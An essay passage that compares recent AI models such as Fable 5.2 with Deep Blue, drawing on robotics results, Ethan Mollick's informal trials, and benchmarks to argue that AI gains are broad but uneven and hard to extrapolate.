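The clearest evidence that a model's abilities spread to new tasks comes from robots. Anthropic writes that Fable 5.2 controls physical robots much better than its earlier models, even in tasks on which it has never explicitly trained. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's account of a public test with a simulated two-armed robot, in which Fable 5.2 beat the other general models and most systems built specifically to control robots. In chess, specialized programs remain far ahead of language models. But robots must also see and grasp objects, which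 a member of IBM's staff had to do for Deep Blue.

Ethan Mollick (2026), who teaches entrepreneurship, tried the same model on unrelated jobs in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with a few lit keys into a game console, a task for which he could find no public instructions. The model read the code of the keyboard's software and wrote six working games on its first attempt. It also planned a business, for which it read the public agendas of 201 local governments, and rebuilt a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941.

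These are single trials that Mollick chose himself, so they are better evidence of the model's range than of its reliability. They also include failures. The first version of the Auden course was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick complained, but it had not noticed anything wrong. He calls the result "jagged" general intelligence, nearly as good as experts at most work on a computer but with gaps that are hard to predict.

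### Where the comparison with chess holds

Poor judgment is a recurring failure. Mollick's model did not detect that its website was dull, and the models in Epoch's November test preferred their own output to better human work. The Center for AI Safety found that agents overrate their own drafts, and its automated judge overrated other agents' work.

Current models can produce a floor plan or a research proposal far faster than anyone can tell whether it is good. Chess programmers had an easier problem, because counting pieces gave them a rough way to evaluate positions with very little computation. Go programmers had no such method until 2006. Extra computing power can produce many drafts, but it helps much less if the system cannot pick the best one. Even a poor evaluator has some value, and adding a critic improved results on freelance projects.

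Progress has been fastest where results are easy to check, much as the chess record would suggest. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Fable 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, and software can check every step of a formal proof. Hong and colleagues found the models better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgment.

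Deep Blue and today's models differ in breadth. No amount of extra speed would have enabled Deep Blue to do anything but play chess. Today's models have uneven skills, but those skills cover most of the work people do on computers, and each new generation has improved at many of these tasks together. Sceptics therefore can't use the comparison with Deep Blue to argue that the gains will stay within one task.

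Chess offers little support to enthusiasts either. People could extrapolate chess ratings because each further gain was more of the same thing, measured in the same way. The Remote Labor Index trend rests on about a year of results, and the testers changed the setup during that time. The remaining projects may also differ in kind from those already done. The Center for AI Safety found that success did not depend on how long a job took a person. Models finished some long jobs in minutes but still couldn't do some quick ones, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. A model could therefore score well above 41 percent and still be unable to transcribe music.
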